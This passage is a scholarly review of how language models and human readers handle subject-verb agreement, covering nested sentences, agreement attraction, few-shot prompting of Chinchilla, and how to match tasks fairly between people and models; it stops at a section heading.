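A transformer has direct access to every earlier word, so it has no obvious need for a small store that can fill up. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on English nested sentences. The version published in 2022 added two sizes of RoBERTa, a transformer that takes in all the words of its input at once, and two Italian transformers. The English LSTM was the baseline. All of these models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest as a measure of ability.

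| Model | Short nested sentences | Long nested sentences: inner verb below chance in |
|---|---|---|
| English LSTM | over 20% errors on the outer verb in all four conditions, fewer on the inner verb | PSP and SPS |
| GPT-2, four sizes | close to no errors on the inner verb, at most 20% on the outer one | PSP |
| RoBERTa, two sizes | close to no errors, except up to 30% for the larger model in PS | PSP and SPS |

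Adding a phrase such as "near the cabinet" lowered the transformers' accuracy on the inner verb from almost perfect to below chance. The GPT-2 models and the LSTM stayed above chance on the outer verb of the same sentences, although that verb is farther from its subject. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that grammatical processing in transformers is brittle compared with that of people.

The English LSTM failed in exactly the two conditions where both kinds of number unit should favour the wrong verb. GPT-2 failed in only one of them, PSP, probably because of its bias toward plural verbs, which have no ending in English. This bias helps in SPS, where the correct inner verb is plural. In PSP the correct inner verb is singular, and the bias adds to the influence of the two plural nouns.

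RoBERTa failed in the same two conditions as the LSTM despite its very different architecture, so errors are weaker evidence of the mechanism behind them. Researchers found the LSTM's small store first and predicted its errors from it, but they found only the errors in the transformers. Lakretz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understood well how these models handled agreement. Below-chance performance in PSP can evidently arise without an LSTM's memory cells, so a person's errors on such sentences can't show what kind of memory they have.

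The short nested sentences also complicate the comparison with people. Italian students and the Italian LSTM both had more trouble with the inner verb, which was the main similarity between them. The English LSTM and the three smaller GPT-2 models had more trouble with the outer verb. The English and Italian LSTMs share an architecture, so the architecture alone does not explain why the inner verb was harder for the Italian one. The language, the training text or the test sentences also contribute.

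### English models and Italian speakers

The titles of both transformer papers contrast the models with humans, and the human data come from the Italian students. The 2021 preprint tested only English models, so its comparison with humans changes both the language and the type of participant. In PSP, a preference for the unmarked verb form would lead a model away from the correct answer in English ("holds") but towards it in Italian.

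At reviewers' request, the 2022 study also tested the two available Italian models. Both did reasonably well when a verb came directly after its subject, but they scored below chance on the outer verb even in short nested sentences with mismatching subjects. Lakretz and colleagues judged that both had too little training to support further conclusions. The study therefore tested competent transformers in English and humans in Italian, but did not compare the two in the same language.

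In *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022) analysed the answers of 270 people who saw pairs of English sentences and chose the more correct one. The sentences in each pair differed only in whether one verb was singular or plural. The test covered nine sentence structures, with 30 meaningful and 30 nonsensical sentences for each. Some were short nested sentences such as "The author that the mechanics like smiles", and the incorrect version had an error in either the inner or the outer verb.

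People were less accurate on nonsense sentences, by about the same amount for both verbs, so there is no sign of the Italian students' particular weakness on the inner verb. But these participants could read both versions in full and took an average of 6.9 seconds per pair, so they had much less need to hold a subject's number in memory.

Lasri and colleagues also gave the sentences to BERT. Its accuracy on the nine structures accounted for 61% of the variation in human accuracy across them for meaningful sentences and 65% for nonsensical ones. But BERT and people seem to make errors for different reasons. Nonsense lowered BERT's accuracy most when an attractor stood between subject and verb, while it also lowered people's accuracy in complex sentences without an attractor, including on the inner verb of nested sentences. None of the nine structures was a long nested sentence, so the study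 can't show whether English speakers would do better than GPT-2 in PSP.

More recent work on nested sentences has mostly moved from agreement to meaning. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six language models with 9,720 comprehension questions about 360 nested sentences. As the nesting became deeper, the models' accuracy fell, and they did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones by a growing margin. This suggests that they relied more on what usually happens in the world as the structure became harder to follow. For people, plausibility helped at some depths and hurt at others. These results don't show how the models would do on the inner verb of a PSP sentence, because a model can correctly choose "loves" over "love" and still lose track of who loves whom.

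The transformers in the 2022 study also had a disadvantage unrelated to their architecture. The students had instructions, 40 practice trials at the start of each session and feedback after every answer, while the models had none of these. According to Lappin's summary of Lampinen's later experiments, two example sentences were enough for even the smaller version of Chinchilla to do at least as well as people.

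## Giving people and models the same task

GPT-2 scored below chance on PSP sentences when its input was only the sentence itself. The Italian students knew what to look for and had practised. Researchers have to rule out this difference in testing as the cause of the gap in scores before concluding that people handle nested sentences better than transformers.

### What a failure shows

Developmental psychologists have long faced the same problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) proposes borrowing their solution, which is to distinguish competence from performance. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When they watch a puppet show, which only requires looking, they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on a surface.

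Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. To avoid that obstacle, researchers taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn syntax.

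Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for the limits of each side, and draws three ways to do this from image-recognition research. One is to impose a human limit on the machine. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several image networks and searched for small changes to a picture that still fooled them. A change that made the networks label a cat as a dog also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.

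Researchers can also give people the same limits as a machine. Some networks label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list that doesn't include "stripes". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, their choices matched the networks' labels more often than expected by chance.

A fair test may even need different materials for people and models. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply when the patch shrinks to a critical size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually until Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit the networks and found the same sharp drop.

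A defender of any system can blame each failure on some obstacle, and Lampinen mentions the criticism that claims about competence are unfalsifiable. The distinction between competence and performance is useful only if researchers remove the suspected obstacle and check whether the failure disappears. Sometimes the failure remains. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million. Firestone could find no superficial explanation and concluded that those networks really lacked some competence.

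### Two sentences of context

Lampinen applied the same reasoning to nested sentences. The students' 40 practice trials per session covered every sentence type in the experiment, far more training than participants get in most psycholinguistic experiments. Without any context, even GPT-3 had done no better than chance in the hardest condition.

Context is especially important when testing models trained on web text. Their training data include jokes, parodies and hurried forum comments, so a wrong verb may be a reasonable prediction of how a long, tangled sentence continues. Lampinen compares a test without context to shouting a question at a stranger in the street. Context is unnecessary for a small network trained only on correct sentences, because its training data contain no other kind.

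Lampinen put a few correct sentences before each test sentence (a few-shot prompt) and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms as before. The shorter prompts had two short nested sentences, such as "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable." The longer prompts had eight sentences, including only one or two long nested sentences, which came from easier conditions such as PPS. The table shows how often Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, preferred the wrong inner verb. The last column shows how often the Italian students missed a wrong inner verb the first time they met one in each condition after practice.

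| Condition | Chinchilla, no prompt | Two examples | Eight examples | Students, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 25.3% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 14.5% |
| SSP | 72.0% | 7.6% | 8.0% | 32.7% |
| PSS | 40.8% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 61.8% |
| PSP | 91.8% | 19.2% | 15.8% | 53.7% |
| PPP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.9% |
| PPS | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 20.0% |
| SPP | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| SPS | 14.9% | 11.8% | 3.6% | 27.3% |

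Two easy sentences lowered the error rate in PSP from 91.8% to 19.2%. A version of Chinchilla a tenth of the size had error rates of 24.6% after two examples and 21.6% after eight, so good performance didn't require the larger model.

Lampinen then made the test harder while keeping the eight examples. Adding two more plural phrases before the verb, such as "by the bushes in the woods", raised the PSP error rate only to 19.5%. Adding another level of nesting raised it to 38.7%. One such sentence begins "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters", and the next verb should be "interrupts". An extra subject at the start therefore caused more errors than extra nouns next to the verb. One would expect the opposite if Chinchilla relied mainly on nearby words. Nobody has tested people on the deeper sentences, but Lampinen notes that the students missed a larger share of violations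 in the easier PSP condition.

### Do examples reveal an ability or teach one?

Several of Lampinen's controls are evidence against the idea that Chinchilla learned to handle nesting from the two sentences in its prompt. If it had, the result would be weak evidence of what it had learned before. The examples shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test sentences, so Chinchilla had no verb form to copy. In the two-sentence prompts, the inner verb always agreed with the noun directly before it. Copying that pattern would produce the wrong verb in PSP, where the noun before the verb is plural.

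Chinchilla could also have succeeded with a less obvious shortcut, making the first verb agree with the second noun. The most informative control rules this out. Lampinen replaced the nested examples with eight successive sentences, such as "The scientist researches what the teachers see", in which the first verb agrees with the first noun. Chinchilla still did much better in PSP than chance or the students. Its errors fell a little further as nested examples replaced the successive ones. Practice with the nested structure therefore helped, but most of the benefit of the examples didn't depend on it.

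Lampinen also tried prompts without any example sentences. An instruction to complete the sentences carefully and with correct grammar made little difference. Introducing the test sentence as one of Noam Chomsky's examples of challenging grammatical sentences reduced errors in every condition, though accuracy in the PSP condition remained below chance. When Lampinen rewrote the plain instruction with syntax as complicated as that of the Chomsky prompt, the improvement was between the two. So part of the benefit came from the prompt's complexity, and part perhaps from its mention of linguistics.

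This suggests that the examples mainly drew on an ability that Chinchilla already had, but the choice of examples still mattered. Lampinen shuffled sentences from the hand-written prompts into three new sets without balancing singulars and plurals. In one set, most sentences had a singular outer subject and a plural inner one, and Chinchilla then made noticeably more errors on test sentences with the opposite pattern. A two-sentence prompt with only one nested example gave a PSP error rate close to the students', so a researcher who tried only that prompt would have reported that Chinchilla and the students performed about equally.

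Examples in a prompt may also affect models differently from the way practice affects people. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compared the effects of repetition on people and on base models, which are language models without instruction tuning. Repetition helped both, but the effect on people's reaction times depended on how much came between the repetitions, while the effect on base models did not. The people were categorising and completing items rather than judging nested sentences, so the result is only a reason for caution about treating forty practice trials and eight sentences in a prompt as different amounts of the same thing.

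### How a fixed bias can affect only hard sentences

Chinchilla did well in several conditions without a prompt, but a prompt helped it a lot in the others. Lampinen suggests this is because a verb's log-probability combines how well the verb fits the likely kinds of text with a fixed bias towards one response. The bias makes no difference to the choice when the fit strongly favours the correct verb, but can reverse it when that evidence is weak.

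Suppose a model has a log-odds bias of 2 towards plural verbs. A negative total here means that it prefers the wrong form.

| Item | No prompt | A prompt adds 2 to the evidence | A prompt removes the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, singular verb correct | 5 − 2 = 3 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 5 |
| Hard, singular verb correct | 1 − 2 = −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Hard, plural verb correct | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 |

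Chinchilla's error rates without a prompt fit this account, averaging 57.5% in the four conditions where the correct inner verb was singular and 5.9% in the four where it was plural. Even in SSS, which has no plural noun to attract the verb, the model chose the plural form a quarter of the time.

Either kind of prompt in the invented example would correct the hard singular item, but they have opposite effects on the hard plural one. Chinchilla's choices of the outer verb therefore help to show what the real prompts did. Without a prompt, it got this verb wrong about 75% of the time when the outer subject was singular and the inner one plural. Two examples reduced that to about 19%, while errors in the reverse case, with a plural outer subject and a singular inner one, stayed at about 6%. Less plural bias alone should have raised the errors in the reverse case, so the evidence for the correct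 verb must have become stronger. But the eight-sentence prompts raised the outer-verb error rate in PSP, where the correct form is plural, from 3.7% to 21.3%, which looks like a weaker plural bias. The longer prompts apparently both strengthened the evidence for the correct verb and weakened the bias, so a fall in the PSP error rate on the inner verb can't be attributed entirely to better handling of nesting.

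### The students at their first encounter

Lampinen also reanalysed the human data to see how people did before they had seen the hardest sentences repeatedly. The first time they saw a wrong inner verb after practice, the students missed it in 53.7% of PSP sentences and 61.8% of PSS sentences. The practice trials included no PSP sentences with a violation, so there is no earlier measure of how the students did on them.

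Lampinen concludes that people may not have been above chance at first. This assumes chance is 50%, but guessing has no fixed miss rate in this task. Each figure also has a margin of error of around 13 percentage points either way, because it comes from about 55 people who gave one answer each.

The students may have improved with experience. In a regression on the PSP sentences, each further encounter lowered the log-odds of a miss by 0.23, but the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). At that rate, a typical student who began by missing 54% of violations would miss about 32% by the fifth encounter. The data are also compatible with a larger improvement or with none. The students may just have become more willing to object.

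On these first encounters, the students' errors followed a different pattern from the unprompted model's. The students missed an average of 46% of violations when the two subjects differed in number and 20% when they matched. Chinchilla missed an average of 37% and 26%, respectively, and this difference was much smaller than the one between singular and plural verbs.

### What remained different

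Lampinen matched the context more closely but acknowledges that other differences remained. The students read Italian, while Chinchilla processed English. The students received feedback after every trial, while the prompts contained only correct sentences and no feedback. Chinchilla had to choose at the verb, whereas the students could wait until the end of the sentence.

The students also had to decide whether one sentence contained a violation, while Chinchilla chose between two verb forms. Signal detection theory shows how much this can matter. On its usual assumptions, a person with sensitivity d′ who chooses between a correct and an incorrect version will be right with probability

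P(correct) = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ gives the share of a normal curve that lies below a value. Anna, the invented reader who missed 45% of violations (d′ = 1.41), would be right 84% of the time in a choice between two versions. Her error rate would be 16%, almost the same as Chinchilla's in PSP after eight examples. Chinchilla's lower error rates therefore don't establish that it was more sensitive to grammar than the students. They do refute the claim that transformers cannot handle these sentences, because that claim rested on below-chance performance that disappeared with two sentences of context.

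Choosing between answers is often easier than producing or judging them, and how much easier depends on the model. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On reasoning problems, they compared having a model produce an answer with having it choose from a set of answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared prompting the model for a judgement with measuring its probabilities directly. Producing an answer or giving a judgement, the more demanding formats, usually lowered performance and tended to lower it more in smaller models. This interaction with model size was significant in three of the four tasks, but not in a set of reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. Within a single model, results in the demanding formats also lagged behind early in training.

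Hu and Frank stress that a test's demands are different from its difficulty. An arithmetic problem with larger numbers is harder but still tests only arithmetic, whereas a word problem also tests reading. Similarly, adding another subject to a nested sentence makes the grammar harder, but asking the model to explain its choice would add a separate demand. If researchers use only a demanding format, a larger model may seem to have gained a grammatical ability when it is only better at answering questions.

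### An ability is not a habit

Close matching suits claims about ability, meaning what people and models can do under good conditions, but is less suitable for claims about everyday processing. People don't normally read after 40 practice trials with feedback, and models don't normally process a sentence after eight grammatical examples, so the results of even a perfectly matched experiment could apply only to trained readers and prompted models.

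Giving people less training makes more sense for studying ordinary comprehension. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each person two practice items and then a single test sentence, so nobody could get used to the structure. The sentence appeared one word every half second, and people had five seconds to answer a question about it. An unprompted model is a closer counterpart to these readers than to the Italian students, though a sentence with no text before it isn't an everyday situation either.

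Rereading raises the same issue. In a 2024 study led by Dentella, people were about 90% accurate on sentences such as "Flavia and Jack avoided Mary and Franck was avoided by Lucy and Flavia." The question was whether Franck avoided anyone, and the expected answer was no. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues call these sentences puzzle statements. They suspected that Dentella's participants had looked back at the statement after seeing the question, so they gave the same items to 120 people, only half of whom could reread the statement.

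| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
| o1 | 100% |

People did worse than Falcon and GPT-4 when they couldn't reread the statement and better when they could. Only o1, an early reasoning model, did better than people in both conditions. Goldberg and colleagues consider the version without rereading more natural, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure how well people understand something they hear or read once. But a transformer still has direct access to the statement when it processes the question, so people who can reread are a closer match for it.

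The answer key was also debatable. In 40% of the items, the question was about actions that people usually return, such as kissing or greeting. If Mary kissed Alice, it is natural to suppose Alice kissed Mary, but the key counted that as an error. People in both conditions made more such errors on these items, as did the weakest models. Goldberg and colleagues also found that the 2024 study had scored a quarter of the models' free-text answers wrongly or ungenerously.

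Assumptions about people can be as misleading as assumptions about models. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other systems against an inflated picture of human competence. Goldberg and colleagues' participants gave "The key to the drawers are on the table" an average rating of 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is on the grammatical side. Anyone who assumed that people reject this sentence would have held models to a standard that people don't meet.

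Human scores depend on how researchers collect them. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with people on questions about pictures. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and looked as long as they liked. The paper also reviewed 101 reports on similar benchmarks, of which 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit.

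### A checklist for matching the task

Researchers should first decide whether they want to compare abilities or ordinary processing, because the two aims often require different choices. Instructions are the simplest thing to match. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) gave GPT models the human raters' instructions, leaving out practical details such as which key to press, and asked for only the rating. The wording of the instructions can change the result. When Goldberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate seven tricky sentences, its ratings matched the 2024 study's answer key on two of them, compared with five when they asked for the ratings a professional linguist would give.

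| | To compare abilities | To compare ordinary processing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Use the same wording for both. With a base model, use examples instead, as Lampinen recommends. | Ask people to read for meaning, and don't describe the task to the model. |
| Examples | Give both the same kind of examples, with no vocabulary from the test. Balance singular and plural, try several sets, and give feedback to both or to neither. | Keep practice short and unlike the test sentences. Give each person few critical sentences, and put ordinary text before the model's. |
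| Presentation | Let people reread when comparing them with a transformer. | Show the text once, or let people read normally and record their eye movements. |
| Response options | Offer both the same choices and score them by the same rule. If the task is to detect errors, include correct sentences and report false alarms. | Use measures that require no judgement, such as reading times for people and surprisal for models. |
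| Time | Give people enough time to check their answer, especially if the model can write out its reasoning. | Keep to a normal reading speed, and take the model's probabilities at the verb without any reasoning first. |

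## Agreement attraction, condition by condition

Even when people and a model do the same task, comparing their overall error rates reveals little, because those rates mostly reflect easy sentences. Linzen (2019) notes that 95% of the subject-verb pairs in Wikipedia have no attractor between them and only 0.25% have three or more. A network that failed on every sentence in that last group would lose only 0.25 percentage points of accuracy. Scores for general word prediction are no more informative. Linzen cites a comparison in which an early transformer predicted the average word better than a recurrent network but made three times as many errors on a set of agreement sentences.

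### Attractors inside relative clauses

Bock and Cutting (1992), in *Regulating mental energy*, asked people to complete two kinds of sentence beginning:

- With a prepositional phrase: "The demo tape from the popular rock singers …"
- With a relative clause: "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers …"

The prepositional phrase and relative clause versions both have eight words and end in the same attractor, so a system that used only word order should make about as many errors on one as on the other. People made more attraction errors after the prepositional phrase. The usual explanation is that a relative clause has more structure around its nouns, which shields the subject from them.

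Linzen and Leonard gave these sentences to people and LSTMs. They recruited 384 people online, who read 32 sentence beginnings in eight conditions, mixed with 56 fillers, and chose "is" or "are" as the next word. Some people saw the words flash up one at a time, some pressed a key to reveal each word, and some saw the whole beginning with no time limit. Linzen and Leonard thought that people in a hurry might fall back on word order and make errors more like a network's. People without a time limit made somewhat fewer errors, but the pattern of errors was much the same in all three versions.

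The comparison used 20 LSTMs with 50 units and 20 with 1,000. People and networks both showed attraction, and in both it was stronger with a singular subject and a plural attractor than the other way round. When that plural attractor was in a relative clause, people chose the wrong verb 22.6% of the time. The larger networks' error rate in their worst condition, apparently the same one, was 24%. When the attractor was in a prepositional phrase, people made slightly more errors, while the networks made far fewer and did better than people. Testing only the relative-clause sentences would have missed this difference.

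The evidence that people treated the two constructions differently is weak. The difference was significant in only one of the three versions, and in the pooled data for singular subjects (p = 0.02). The networks showed a large difference, so the safer conclusion is that relative clauses were a special problem for these networks but not for people.

Linzen and Leonard also tested whether two attractors cause more errors than one, using sentences like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees". They varied whether "worms" and "trees" were singular or plural, and in some versions replaced "the worms" with "quickly". People's errors depended mainly on whether "worms" was plural. Making "trees" plural as well had no significant effect, and people made errors 12.7% of the time when both were plural. The networks made very few errors when only "trees" was plural, more when only "worms" was, and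 most when both were.

The networks seemed to use a shortcut, treating a long relative clause as probably finished because most are short. Linzen and Leonard checked this with "The lion that the tigers ate", adding first "hungry" and then "extremely hungry" before "tigers". As the clause grew, the networks got better at the verb after "ate", which must agree with "lion". They got worse at the verb inside the clause, which must agree with "tigers", even though "tigers" came directly before it. Averaging the results for the two verbs would have hidden both trends.

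The same shortcut can produce errors that look human. Linzen and Leonard attribute people's errors in the bird sentences to "worms" being the attractor nearer to the subject. The networks made errors because "worms" is also the object of the relative clause. When Linzen and Leonard reordered the sentence to "the bird near the trees that eats the worms", the networks' error rate more than doubled, and "trees" still had no effect, although it was now the nearer noun.

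One objection to this study is that its networks, like the first LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained in 2016, learned only to classify the next verb as singular or plural. Arehalli and Linzen point out that this training does not reward a network for learning other parts of grammar that might help it find the subject. The networks' trouble with relative clauses could therefore come from the training task rather than the architecture.

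### Six human experiments, simulated

Arehalli and Linzen answered this objection by using networks trained to predict words. They simulated six human experiments, including Bock and Cutting's.

Two other conditions concern the distance between a noun and the verb. In "the threat to the presidents of the company", "company" is right next to the verb, but "presidents" is closer to it in the structure of the sentence, because "of the company" belongs to the phrase about the presidents. Franck, Vigliocco and Nicol (2002) found that the structurally closer noun caused more agreement errors. Haskell and MacDonald (2005) used subjects such as "the boy or the girls", whose two nouns are equally close to the verb in structure. English has no settled rule for these subjects, and people used plural verbs more often when the plural noun came last.

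Meaning also affects attraction. Humphreys and Bock (2005) found more plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "the gang near the motorcycles". The first phrase suggests separate people on separate motorcycles, while the second suggests one group in one place. Parker and An (2018) measured reading times and found more attraction in sentences like "The waitress who sat near the girls unsurprisingly were unhappy" than in sentences that began "The waitress who sat the girls", where "the girls" is the direct object of "sat". They suggest that people remember a direct object more distinctly and so confuse it less with the subject.

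The remaining experiment, by Wagers and colleagues, used sentences such as "The musicians who the reviewer praise so highly will probably win a Grammy". The plural "musicians" made readers slow down less at the wrong verb, "praise", even though the noun is outside the relative clause. The plural did not slow readers down when the verb was correct.

Arehalli and Linzen trained five LSTMs on Wikipedia and newspaper text, and five more with additional training in syntax. They also tested the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For the four experiments in which people completed sentences, they compared rates of singular and plural verbs, applying the one-sample rule to the models. For the two reading experiments, they used surprisal.

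| Finding in people | LSTM | LSTM with syntax training | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural attractors are stronger than singular ones | yes | yes | yes |
| Attractors in prepositional phrases are stronger than those in relative clauses | no | no | no |
| The structurally closer noun is stronger than the one next to the verb | reversed | reversed | yes |
| More plural verbs after "the boy or the girls" than after "the boys or the girl" | yes, but weaker | yes, but weaker | yes, but weaker |
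| More plural verbs after "the gang on the motorcycles" than after "the gang near the motorcycles" | no | no | no |
| "Near the girls" is a stronger attractor than "the girls" as direct object | no | no | yes |
| A noun outside a relative clause attracts the verb inside it | yes | yes | no |
| Attraction is stronger in ungrammatical sentences than in grammatical ones | yes | yes | no |

In every column, the models reproduced four of the eight findings, but GPT-2's four differ from the LSTMs'. The score alone would make the models look equally human-like and hide the fact that they fail on different findings.

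Some entries also overstate or understate how closely the models matched people. The LSTMs count as reproducing the last finding because they showed weaker attraction in grammatical sentences, but Wagers and colleagues' readers showed none there. GPT-2 counts as failing on nouns outside the relative clause because it showed no significant effect overall. The effect did appear when Arehalli and Linzen looked only at sentences with a singular subject, where people show the most attraction.

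A model's error rates were a poor guide to whether it matched the human pattern across conditions. Arehalli and Linzen consider the LSTMs' very high error rates with an attractor (often above 50%, against under 15% for people) largely irrelevant, since they were interested in differences between conditions. In the simulation of Bock and Cutting's experiment, GPT-2's error rates were only 1.2% to 7.7%, yet it also failed to show the difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses. In the simulation of Franck and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2 matched the human pattern, and its error rates of 1.9% to 9.2% were close to the human range of 1.3% to 9.6%.

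Arehalli and Linzen suggest that the LSTMs fail because they track word order more than sentence structure, which fits both failures on structure. They suspect that the failure with the gang and the motorcycles has a different cause, since a network trained only on text may not learn how people picture a scene.

### Extra syntax training, training text and model size

The additional training in syntax was meant to help with structure. Besides predicting the next word, these LSTMs had to give the current word a supertag, a label that records how the word combines with its neighbours. The training had no detectable effect on either of the findings about structure, but it strengthened the singular-plural asymmetry and the effect of noun order in "the boy or the girls", and it weakened attraction in the grammatical sentences about the waitress.

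Arehalli and Linzen count all three changes as steps towards human behaviour, and argue that random variation would have produced changes in both directions. But if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the human direction one time in eight. Parker and An also did not report an analysis of the grammatical sentences, so the last change can't be compared with a human result from the same experiment.

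The extra training on supertags may have added little, because an LSTM trained only to predict words had already learned nearly as much about them. Arehalli and Linzen left this LSTM unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict supertags from its activity. The classifier was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a network trained on both tasks and 71.2% for always guessing a word's most common supertag. The word-prediction LSTM's errors still didn't follow the human pattern.

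Changing the training text made a clearer difference. Arehalli and Linzen trained five LSTMs on about 80 million words of Wikipedia and five on about a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, then repeated the three simulations that concern structure and distance. The *Journal* networks showed more attraction from relative clauses than from prepositional phrases, the opposite of the human result, while the Wikipedia networks showed no difference. But the *Journal* networks came closer to people with "the boy or the girls", so neither text was better in every simulation. Both sets of networks wrongly gave more weight to the noun next to the verb than to the structurally closer one.

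These corpora differ in both size and style, so it's hard to tell which mattered. Arehalli and Linzen expected networks to be more human-like on a construction if they had seen more examples of it in training, so they counted constructions in each corpus. Subjects joined by "or" are more common in Wikipedia (0.35 per hundred sentences, against 0.23 in the *Journal*), but the Wikipedia networks were less human-like on them. Arehalli and Linzen suggest that those networks learned from the examples that the order of the two nouns doesn't matter. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. A proper test would need equal amounts of text in each style.

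Testing more models gives some idea of how stable such results are. In *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers* (2023), Wilson, Zhou and Frank tested 32 versions of T5, a transformer that turns one text into another. They trained each version to change sentences from past to present tense, such as "the professor liked the dean" to "the professor likes the dean". "Liked" is the same for singular and plural subjects, so the model has to find the subject to choose between "like" and "likes". None of the training sentences had a noun between subject and verb that could have shown which noun the verb agrees with.

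Most of the 32 models showed the human asymmetry between singular and plural. Only two made significantly more errors with prepositional phrases than with relative clauses, and four made significantly fewer. All 32 made more errors when the attractor was next to the verb than when it was structurally closer, and the difference was significant in 30. Some of these test sentences were structurally ambiguous, but Wilson and colleagues saw essentially the same preference in a preliminary test with Franck and colleagues' own materials. GPT-2's human-like result on structural distance is therefore not typical of transformers.

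Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors were not more human-like. More training text usually helped as well. Models trained on simple English, such as speech to children, were an exception. With more of this text, they made more errors on sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun right before the verb. Only five models were trained this way, so this may not hold more generally.

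Results on this effect have differed even within the same research group. Wilson and colleagues note that Arehalli and Linzen (2020), in *Neural Language Models Capture Some, But Not All, Agreement Attraction Effects*, found stronger attraction from prepositional phrases than from relative clauses in LSTMs. The 2024 simulations, including those with networks trained only on Wikipedia, showed no such difference. Because the effect is so unstable, a match or mismatch with human results in a single set of networks is weak evidence.

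### Transformers on two constructions

Von der Malsburg and Padó compared human readers with eleven transformers from four families, ranging from 124 million to 4 billion parameters. The sentences and reading times came from two of Wagers and colleagues' experiments. In one experiment, the attractor was in a prepositional phrase ("The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed"). In the other, it came before an object relative clause, which describes a noun that is the object of the clause's verb ("The marines who the officer want to promote").

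In both experiments, people showed attraction only when the subject was singular and the verb was wrong. The table shows how a mismatching attractor changed the models' surprisal at the verb.

| Subject and verb | People | Models, prepositional phrase | Models, relative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular subject, correct verb | no effect | no overall effect | different effects in different models |
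| Singular subject, wrong verb | attraction | lower in all 11, by 2.4 bits on average | lower in 8 of 11 |
| Plural subject, correct verb | no effect | no overall effect | lower in 10 of 11 |
| Plural subject, wrong verb | no effect | lower in 9 of 11, by 0.4 bits on average | lower on average, about as much as with a singular subject |

In sentences with prepositional phrases, the models come close to the human pattern. They differ mainly in showing a small attraction effect when the subject is plural and the verb doesn't agree with it. Von der Malsburg and Padó are reluctant to count this as a failure. Few reading studies have tested this condition, and two studies of sentence production found attraction in it.

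The models did much worse on relative clauses. None reproduced the whole human pattern, and they disagreed with one another, especially across families. The strangest result is for plural subjects with a correct verb, as in "The marine who the officers want to promote". A singular "marine" should make the plural verb "want" more surprising, if it has any effect, but in ten of the eleven models it made the verb less surprising.

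Arehalli and Linzen's LSTMs are older and weaker than the transformers, but they look more human on the same relative-clause sentences because they showed more attraction with ungrammatical verbs than with grammatical ones.

Von der Malsburg and Padó consider several possible reasons for the difference between the constructions. The relative clauses had verbs like "want", which are harder to predict than "was" and "were", so the models' probabilities may be less reliable there. If so, larger models should do better, but the Gemma 3 models, which included the largest, matched people least closely. Models trained only on English matched people more closely than multilingual ones did, though not with prepositional phrases.

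They also suggest that the models may have learned attraction errors from their training text. Wagers and colleagues mention that such errors appear even in well-edited newspapers, and quote Ronald Reagan saying that "the sheer weight of all these figures make them harder to understand". If errors after prepositional phrases are the most common kind in writing, copying could explain why the models match people on prepositional phrases but not on relative clauses. Testing this would require counting the errors in the training data.

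### Surprisal is not an error rate

The comparison with reading times measured surprisal, which can show a clear attraction effect even when a model makes almost no errors. After "The slogan on the poster", the eleven models on average gave "was" a surprisal of 5.5 bits and "were" 12.7 bits, making "were" about 150 times less probable. After "The slogan on the posters", the averages were about 5.4 and 10.4 bits, making "were" only about 30 times less probable. This is a strong attraction effect, but on a typical sentence winner-takes-all scoring gives no errors in either condition, and the one-sample rule gives an error rate of about 0.7% without the plural attractor and 3% with it.

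Counting errors doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In Lasri and colleagues' experiment, the same sentence structures tended to be hard for people and BERT, but BERT's accuracy varied much more between structures than people's did. A correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it would be perfect even if BERT lost 30 percentage points wherever people lost 5. When Lasri and colleagues compared how much accuracy people and BERT lost on each structure in nonsense sentences, BERT's losses accounted for 52% of the variation in people's, a somewhat weaker match than for accuracy itself.

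### Look-alike nouns in four languages

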